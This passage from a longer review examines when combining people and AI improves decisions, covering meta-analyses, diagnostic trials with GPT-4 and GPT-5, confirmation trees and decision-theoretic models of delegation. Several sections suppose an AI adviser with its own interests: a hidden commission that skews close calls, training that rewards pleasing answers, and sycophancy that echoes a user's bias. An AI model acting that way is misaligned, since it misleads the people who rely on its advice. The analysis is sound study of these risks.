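Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. The researchers converted each into Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People did much better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64). But the pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone:

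| Comparisons with the better partner | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One of the pooled papers has an example of each of the last two rows. In both tasks, participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and had an AI that was right 73% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the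 AI gets it wrong. They did not test this, but a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so that skill mattered in nearly all of them.

All these experiments predate the models people use now. Their results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular task. Just three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the AI only the parts it did better. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to establish a benefit.

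### Feedback and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's explanations or its confidence had no reliable effect, though many designers had hoped that either would help people make better use of the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

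When the AI explained its answers, the pair tended to beat the better of the two working alone if people also got feedback (*g* = 0.30), but did clearly worse if they didn't (*g* = −0.31). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it was any good. For example, a doctor who sees an AI point to a shadow on a scan, and later hears that the shadow was harmless, learns something about when to doubt the AI. Without that feedback, the explanation may only make the AI's answer more convincing.

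This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as they say. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Shaw and Nave assigned feedback at random in their logic puzzles, but only together with payment for right answers.

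The form of an explanation may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who had no advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% in the other two groups that had advice.

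GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step: it was right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% when it only named a diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its lists. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But it was no longer reliable when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Some of the 12.2 points may therefore come from better answers instead of better explanations.

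### Doctors with models

The best-known trial of doctors with a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the source of the GPT-4 figures quoted earlier from Sánchez's review. In late 2023, 50 American doctors spent an hour on difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. After adjustment, that half scored 2 points higher than the others (95% interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

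The doctors using GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested neither explanation. GPT-4 alone also had some advantage in the comparison, because the researchers had refined its prompt while the doctors wrote their own.

Pooling the later research has not settled the question. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies up to June 2025, and only two of them could be combined on diagnostic accuracy. Together, those two suggest that doctors with a model are right 1.59 times as often as doctors without one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so doctors with a model could be much less accurate or much more accurate. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with the model did not always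 do better than the model.

Two newer trials gave doctors more structured help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's answer before giving their own, and others answered first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnose complex cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. An answer could list up to three diagnoses and counted as right if one of them was correct.

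| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

(Everett and colleagues give 90% for the model in their summary and 87% in their results.) In both newer trials, doctors did better with the model than without it (augmentation), but they did not outperform the model alone. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance with GPT-4, but about 20 points with GPT-5.

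The kidney trial also shows that doctors missed much of the possible benefit by keeping wrong answers when GPT-5's suggestion was right. They corrected only 85 of 178 such answers. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong, but this is little evidence of how well doctors resist bad advice because, judging by the reported percentages, the 69 are all the answers that were right at first, including those GPT-5 agreed with.

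Doctors may also put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. Those in the AI group scored only 25% before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37% in the group that never received one, though chance could explain part of this gap. Reduced effort could also have lowered the 75% score for doctors without the model in Everett and colleagues' trial, because it comes from first answers by doctors who expected a second opinion. But that score is close to the 74% in Goh and colleagues' trial, so it is probably about right.

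Everett and colleagues wanted two independent opinions, so they told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. But the doctors pasted in the case and their own answer together, and judging by the transcripts, the doctor's answer probably influenced the model's. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should therefore get the model's answer before sharing their own.

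Two other trials went beyond written cases. In one, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients in 260 consultations. An assistant running on GPT-4o listened in and displayed suggestions in about half of them. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 62% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in real consultations. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the research.

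The largest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), involved real patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during the visit. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the model, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts reviewed a sample of the notes and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with the model.

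The officers also often didn't fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified only 28% of the time. The trial can't show whether the patients would have done better if the officers had followed more of the advice. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, which leaves little room for any adviser to improve their outcomes.

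### Judging separately

In nearly all these experiments, somebody had to decide whether to believe the AI. A hybrid confirmation tree avoids this. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. Either way, at least one person has reached the final answer without help. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI.

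Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree in *Beyond AI advice* on ten datasets from earlier experiments, covering skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, news headlines, predictions of rearrest and more. They simulated its use by taking the judgements people had made alone, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and working out what each pair and the AI would have decided with the tree. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

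It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison was with one advised person, so some of the gain may come from having more human judgement.

The tree's advantage came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person reached that answer independently 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person got it right 47% of the time. Advised people therefore did better when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of all cases, and they lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

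Let *h* be the chance that the first person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right, independently of each other. Let *r* be the chance that a disagreement ends in the right answer when the AI is right, and *w* the chance that it does when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of either procedure is then

$$ha + h(1-a)\,w + (1-h)\,a\,r$$

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the second person's errors are also independent, *r* and *w* are both 0.7 for the tree.

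| Case | How often | Ordinary advice | Tree, independent errors | Tree, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Only the person right | 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.112 | 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098 | 0.14 × 0.47 = 0.066 |
| Only the AI right | 0.24 | 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.082 | 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.168 | 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.170 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total accuracy | | 0.754 | 0.826 | 0.796 |

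If errors are independent, the tree beats both the people and the AI. With the rates that Berger and colleagues observed, it still beats ordinary advice but no longer beats the AI alone. As the second row shows, cases that mislead the AI often mislead the second person too, so that person catches fewer of the AI's errors than their general accuracy would suggest.

This example combines rates averaged over ten datasets with accuracies made up for illustration, so the third decimal place isn't meaningful. But the averages alone lead to the same conclusion. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The tree therefore corrected the AI in 0.13 × 0.47, or about 6% of cases, and wrongly overruled it in 0.21 × 0.29, also about 6%. Ordinary advice was about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that wants only accuracy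 may do as well with the AI by itself, but there is good reason to consider the tree if every decision needs a person behind it.

Berger and colleagues also measured how well people told right advice from wrong. If *H* is the share of right advice they follow and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who can't tell the difference scores 0, and someone who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice scores about 2. The average rates above, with *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.20, give about 0.43. People were also too reluctant to follow any advice that contradicted them, in contrast to the cognitive surrender of people who consult a chatbot before forming a view.

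The choice of second person makes a large difference. When the first person was in the weakest third at the task and the second was in the strongest third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than the first person with advice. With a weak second person, the tree was slightly less accurate than the first person with advice. Because the tree consults the second person in only a minority of cases, a clinic could have junior doctors judge every case and senior doctors judge only the disagreements.

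The tree also fails when people can't do the task. On one set of hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, about chance, and a simple program 87%. The tree did worse there than three of the seven forms of explained advice. Even with independent errors, the formula gives the tree about 70% from those two accuracies, 17 points below the program alone.

### Weighting by confidence

The tree ignores how sure anyone is. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined judgements with a formula that uses this information. For a choice between two options, let *x* be a judge's confidence, with a plus sign if they choose the first option and a minus sign if they choose the second. The probability that the first option is right is

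$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

where *H* stands for the human and *M* for the model. The weights β come from past cases with known answers, and a judge whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy gets a larger weight. Suppose the weights are 0.02 for the person and 0.03 for the model, with β₀ at zero and both confidence scales running to 100. If the person chooses the first option with confidence 80 and the model the second with confidence 30, the sum is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, and the first option has a 67% chance of being right. The person wins despite having the smaller weight, because the model is unsure.

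Yáñez and colleagues tried this on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results, using judgements from 171 experts and three Llama 2 models. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every combination of models. This was possible because both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident, and because they found different items difficult. The researchers chose models and test items to keep the accuracy gap small, and they expected the benefit to shrink if models kept improving. Unlike the tree, their method needs past cases to set the weights, so it doesn't suit a one-off decision.

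### Why the gain shrinks as models improve

A simpler way to use confidence is to take the model's answer when its confidence is high and a person's answer when it is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Rishub Jain and colleagues, AI raters judged the factual accuracy of text better than people did, even people with AI assistance. But choosing between the AI's rating and an assisted person's rating in this way worked better than relying on either alone.

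Jain later led a broader test with less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including hard science questions, questions about long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered them. On the 952 questions in the main test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rule for switching between them scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone.

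People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored no more than 77.8%. If people and the model had made independent errors, that share would have been 0.311 × 0.499, or 15.5%. Many of the questions the model got wrong were also hard for people. The model's confidence was of little use in identifying the questions that only people got right. On the questions about deception, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

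On 122 questions where the model was especially unsure, Xu and colleagues showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the model, so this kind of help does little for a rule that relies on people to catch the model's mistakes.

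The experiment used members of the public and one small model, and it was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. Experts might have added more. But simple arithmetic suggests that better models will leave people less to add. In this experiment, people got the right answer on about 29% of the questions the model got wrong. The table assumes that this share stays the same as models improve. Its last column shows how accurate each person must be for a confirmation tree to beat the AI alone, which with independent errors requires

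$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Accuracy of the AI | Most that perfect switching could add | Accuracy people need for the tree to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 8.9 points | 60% |
| 80% | 5.7 points | 67% |
| 90% | 2.9 points | 75% |
| 95% | 1.4 points | 81% |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 91% |

Shared errors, like those in Berger and colleagues' data, raise the figures in the last column. A small gain can still be worth having. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, perfect switching would correct nearly 3,000 mistakes in a million cancer scans, although no one has a way to switch perfectly.

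The people in this experiment came closest to the model in one test of deception, where they were right 83% of the time and the model 82%. They tended to notice attempts to manipulate someone, while the model noticed technical threats. A person may therefore still help with that kind of task, even when the model knows far more.

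## When is it rational to hand a decision over?

A person who adds little to a model's accuracy still spends time on every decision. It can therefore make sense to hand a decision over even to a model that judges slightly worse than its user. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *a* the AI's chance of being right, *h* yours, and *c* the cost of deciding for yourself. A simple rule is to delegate when

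$$(1-a)\,L < (1-h)\,L + c$$

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000, the AI is right 90% of the time, you are right 85% of the time, and deciding yourself takes $20 worth of your time. The AI's expected loss is $100. Yours is $150, plus $20 for your time, so delegating saves $70 on average. It would still save $10 if the AI were right only 84% of the time.

You could also let the AI decide and then review its choice. If a review costs $30, catches 40% of the AI's errors and adds none, it prevents $40 of expected loss, for a net gain of $10. But a reviewer who wrongly overrules one in 90 of the AI's correct answers adds $10 of expected loss, which cancels that gain. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people rejected correct advice far more often than that.

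The rule assumes that you know both accuracies, that you and the AI count the same outcomes as mistakes, and that the AI faces the same choices you would.

### Accuracy and total trust

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, relax these assumptions one at a time. They describe an agent by its accuracy, its values (how closely its aims match yours) and its reach (which choices are available to it). They begin with an agent that shares your values and reach and differs from you only in its beliefs.

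Suppose a company will either grow or shrink next year, and you think both are equally likely. Option 1 pays 1 if the company grows and loses 1 if it shrinks, while option 2 does the reverse. The AI gives growth an 80% chance if the company is going to grow, and gives shrinking a 90% chance if it is going to shrink.

| What will happen | AI's expected payoff from option 1 | AI's expected payoff from option 2 | AI's choice | You receive |
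|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Option 1 | 1 |
| Shrinking | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Option 2 | 1 |

If you decide alone, either option is worth 0 to you, while delegating is worth 1. The AI is never certain, but it always favors the right option.

Delegating every decision requires what philosophers call total trust. You totally trust an agent if, whenever you learn that it expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, you also expect *X* to be at least *t*:

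$$E_{\text{you}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \ge t\big] \ge t$$

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the agent shares your values, you should be willing to let it make any decision if and only if you totally trust it. The proof that total trust is necessary uses a choice between a sure payment of *t* and an uncertain payment *X*. The agent takes *X* when it expects *X* to pay at least *t*. If learning that the agent expects this would still leave you expecting less than *t*, you would do better to take the sure payment yourself. Every failure of total trust therefore produces at least one decision that you should keep.

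An accurate adviser can fail this test. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time but always 99% sure, and an action gains $100 if the AI is right and loses $2,000 if it is wrong. At the AI's stated confidence, the expected gain is 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $2,000 = $79, but at its actual accuracy, the expected result is 0.90 × $100 − 0.10 × $2,000 = −$110, a loss. You could safely let this AI make even-money bets, but not decisions where a mistake loses twenty times what a success gains.

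### An agent with its own interests

Suppose somebody pays the agent in the first example a private commission *k* whenever it picks option 1. If the company is going to grow, the agent picks option 1 anyway. If the company is going to shrink, the agent compares −0.8 + *k* with 0.8, so it still chooses well until *k* exceeds 1.6. Beyond that it always picks option 1, and delegation gains nothing over deciding alone. So a good agent can be worth using even with a fairly large conflict of interest.

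The limit depends on how sure the agent is. If it gives shrinking a probability *q*, the commission changes its choice once *k* is greater than 4*q* − 2, which is 1.6 at 90% but only 0.4 at 60%. Small commissions therefore affect close calls first, where you are least likely to notice. Delegating can also leave you worse off than deciding yourself. If you already thought the company had a 70% chance of shrinking, you could earn 0.4 on average by picking option 2, while an agent with a large enough commission would lose you 0.4. Training that rewards pleasing answers can work like a commission on whatever the user wants to hear, even when no money is involved.

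Someone who wants to delegate every decision should not accept any commission, however small. With *k* = 0.01, the agent would choose a sure 5.00 for you over a sure 5.005. Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the agent knows its own beliefs and values and that a wide enough range of choices could arise. Under these assumptions, you should delegate every choice only if the agent would share all the strict preferences you would have after learning exactly what it believes and wants. To prove this, they take any disagreement and construct two options whose results differ only in the situation where you and the agent disagree, so delegating that choice can only make you worse off.

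They therefore conclude that universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment. The result is a good reason not to give an AI blanket authority, but it doesn't show how severe the harm would be, because a loss of half a cent counts as a failure just as a ruinous one does. It also doesn't show how often the harmful choices would come up.

### Delegating one kind of decision

Imperfect alignment matters less if you delegate only one kind of decision. In another of their examples, you think there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. A forecaster gives rain a 60% chance whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it isn't. If you let the forecaster decide, it will buy when the price is below its estimate. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, it buys only winning tickets, and at any other price it does what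 you would have done. It is therefore rational to delegate, whatever the price turns out to be.

You and the forecaster would still disagree. If it said 60% and the ticket cost 90 cents, you would want the ticket because you would know that rain was coming, but the forecaster would refuse it. You lose nothing by delegating here, because on your own you would have refused too. You would lose money if the 90-cent ticket counted only on days when the forecaster said 60%, because the forecaster would turn down a ticket that gains 10 cents on half of all days and loses nothing on the rest. The proof about universal delegation relies on specially built choices like this one, which someone who buys only ordinary tickets can ignore.

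Whether to delegate also depends on reach, meaning which options each party can get to. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can reach three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can reach those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each is offered a random box from those they can reach, Alice makes 0.67 on average and Bob makes 1.9, so Alice would gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept 1 each time. Greater reach can also do harm. An agent that watches air fares all night may find a bargain while you sleep, but it can also buy a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

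Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a net score, which adds up losses and missed gains and subtracts the gains made. This score gives gains too much weight. Suppose two agents face the same choices, with gains of 10 on offer. The first gains all 10 but loses 8, and the second gains 7 and loses 3. The first gets the better net score, although it leaves you with 2 and the second leaves you with 4. Comparing average payoffs, as with Alice and Bob, avoids this problem.

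### Who really decides?

A person may keep the right to decide and still have little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. An informed boss picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. If she is informed with probability *p* and the subordinate with probability *q*, and his favourite is worth a share *α* of *B* to her on average, she can expect

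$$pB + (1-p)\,q\,\alpha B$$

before the cost of informing herself. Take *B* = 100, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.7. She gets 70.4, and the subordinate's proposal goes through 72% of the time, although she could overrule every one. Approving proposals without checking them is rational here. How much it costs her depends on *α*, which she may not know.

In this model, a boss has two main reasons to give up formal authority. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects and is more willing to take the job. Neither reason obviously applies to a language model. There is little evidence that a language model searches less thoroughly because its user might reject the result, so a user probably loses less than a boss would by keeping the right to overrule. The user may instead be the one who puts in less effort, as the doctors in the kidney trial may have done.

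*Behavioural feasible set* (Taejin Park, 2026) extends the argument to models that companies buy. A model that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even though a manager signs off. A manager who picks one of three plans has no say over the plans the model left out. Park also describes a "stacked delegation", in which the company delegates to a model whose limits the developer has already set.

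Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama on 20 decisions with two options each. Post-training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since developers want models to refuse dangerous requests under pressure, and Park accepts that there is a trade-off between safety and flexibility. But a company can't tell from a single recommendation whether the model took the company's circumstances into account or would have given any company the same advice.

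### Asking for advice or giving up the decision

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that it is often better to let a biased expert decide than to take the expert's advice and decide yourself. This holds as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with your own uncertainty.

Suppose the right share of your savings to put into stocks could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely. An adviser knows the right figure but always prefers one 10 points higher. If you hand over the decision, you end up 10 points too high. If you keep it, you can't correct the recommendation by subtracting 10, because the adviser would expect that and add more. In the standard model of this kind of advice, the most the adviser can credibly tell you is whether the right figure is above or below 30%, and you then choose 65% or 15%. (At exactly 30%, the adviser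 would like 40%, which is halfway between those two choices, so it gains nothing by lying.) Your typical error is about 18 points. With no advice, you would choose 50% and typically miss by 29 points, so delegation is worthwhile until the adviser's bias reaches 29 points.

This reasoning requires an adviser who anticipates your response. A language model with a consistent bias may not do that, and if you know the bias, you can correct for it and keep the decision. But a company that retrains its model to sell more could still anticipate your response.

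Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's result can fail if you don't know when your interests conflict, which is the usual position of someone using an AI. In their laboratory game, a worker knows which of three projects is best. The two sides usually want the same project, but sometimes they want opposite ones, and only the worker knows when. The manager can ask for advice, delegate, or delegate with some projects ruled out. The payoffs in the game give a self-interested worker's manager these average earnings:

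| Projects the worker may choose | Interests agree 90% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85 | 60 | 43 |
| Two, without the worker's favourite in a conflict | 65 | 70 | 73 |
| Only the manager's favourite in a conflict | 36 | 64 | 83 |

Ruling out one project therefore turns a poor arrangement into a good one when interests agree 60% of the time. The managers in the experiment restricted workers more as their interests diverged, but weaker alignment didn't make managers consistently more or less likely to delegate. Advice worked better than the simplest theories predicted, because workers mostly told the truth unless their interests actually conflicted with the managers' interests.

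Economists also disagree about keeping a veto. Dessein found that it usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, whereas *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* shows that a veto can beat delegation if it discourages agents from proposing bad projects. With AI, a veto has the more basic use of letting someone catch factual errors. The expert in these economic models may have the wrong aims but knows the facts, while a language model can get the facts wrong. Whether checking for such errors is worthwhile depends on the same figures as the $30 review.

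### Does an authority's view replace your own reasons?

Philosophers have a related dispute about how much weight to give someone who knows better. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, as *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) explains, is that an authority is normally legitimate if you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This is close to the expected-loss rule. But Raz adds that the directive should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them, which he calls pre-emption. A driver who accepts the law's authority at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. In 2012, Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to beliefs.

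The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose you and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 90% of the time, you are right 85%, and your errors are independent. You will disagree on 22% of the questions, and the AI will be right on 61% of those. If you overrule it on a random half of the disagreements, you will be right 87.5% of the time overall, instead of the 90% you would get by always deferring. Zagzebski points to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, but people choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

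Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that even if you should always follow an authority, you could do so by giving its view enough weight to outweigh everything else, without setting your own reasons aside. She also denies that you should always follow it, because someone who makes an exception when certain that the authority is wrong should do better than someone who never does. Zagzebski allows that you may stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey argues that you can see this is absurd only by weighing it against what you already know. She would treat every expert as an adviser, much as jurors treat an expert witness.

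Lackey is right in principle, but making exceptions helps only people who choose them well. Suppose you overrule the AI on 2% of the questions above. If you are right on 95% of those, your accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%. If you are right on only 40%, it falls to 89.6%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's warning about clinicians who see too many exceptions, or "broken legs", applies here.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems. If an AI has properly accounted for everything you know, weighing your own reasons again counts them twice, so you should accept its answer. But if you have information the AI lacks, such as a promise your landlord made on the phone, you shouldn't ignore that information. You can usually tell a language model about the promise and ask again.

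Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that pre-emption is riskier with AI than with human experts. A system with an impressive record may lead users to assume that it has considered everything, and it may show no hesitation when it is out of its depth. He would have people defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four cases:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
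- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider

Lange presents this as an alternative to pre-emption, but the user still defers in ordinary cases and must only stay alert for exceptions. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, though some medical imaging programs come close. A general chatbot often fails the first condition because nobody has validated it for most of the things people ask.

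The expected-loss rule doesn't require an adviser to be a genuine expert. People already rely on thermometers without considering them experts. So the rule can apply even if *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) is right that an AI system can't have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions, and that people have no duty to rely on it.

### Deferring on moral questions

The rule is harder to apply to moral questions, because using it requires knowing how often the AI is right. You can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that any comparable check on moral expertise is itself controversial. Lackey adds that people who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about who the experts are.

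Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice by arguing that people's own reflections may be biased and that thinking longer can just produce better excuses. In Lackey's example, someone who knows they are bad at noticing sexist remarks would do well to take the word of a colleague who is good at it. This works only if the adviser doesn't share the bias, but a sycophantic model in effect reproduces its user's bias.

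We can partly check a model's moral judgement without agreeing on a moral standard, by testing whether its answers are consistent. A model fails this test if its answer to both questions about the injured deer is "no". A model that passes may still have poor moral judgement.

Lackey thinks people can still choose good moral advisers. She describes a hospital ethics consultant who explains the options, listens to the family's concerns and answers questions thoughtfully. The family can judge all of this without knowing who is right about the moral question. An AI adviser could help in the same way, and Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that models are good at listing what matters in a dilemma. But a chatbot can easily be patient and clear, and Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made even absurd health claims more believable. These qualities are therefore weaker evidence of good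 judgement in a chatbot than in a person, and they give people more reason to ask it for considerations than for a verdict.

### Untested cases and imperfect reasoners

The 90% in the opening example would normally come from a test, and your question may differ from the ones in that test. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot, whose reliability can vary from one query to the next, than for a calculator, which does one kind of task. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws this contrast.

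Uncertainty about accuracy isn't enough to rule out delegation. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the AI is right 97% of the time on your kind of question, and a 25% chance that it is right only 69% of the time. The average is still 90%, so the expected loss on a single decision is still $100. Over 100 decisions, the difference between the two cases becomes large:

| | Expected loss over 100 decisions |
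|---|---|
| You decide them all | $17,000 |
| AI decides, if it is right 97% of the time | $3,000 |
| AI decides, if it is right 69% of the time | $31,000 |
| AI decides, and you don't know which | $10,000 |
| You find out first, then choose | $6,500 |

Handing the decision to an AI without knowing how well it judges is better than deciding alone, but it is worth paying up to $3,500 to find out first. You could test the AI on past cases whose outcomes you know.

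Herrmann and colleagues also simulated people who learn by alternating between delegating and deciding for themselves. The simulated people generally settled on the better policy. But Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Someone choosing a pension, for example, can't make the choice 100 times to learn whether to delegate it. Average dollar losses are also the wrong measure for a decision that could ruin you, as the betting task with the red and blue boxes illustrated.

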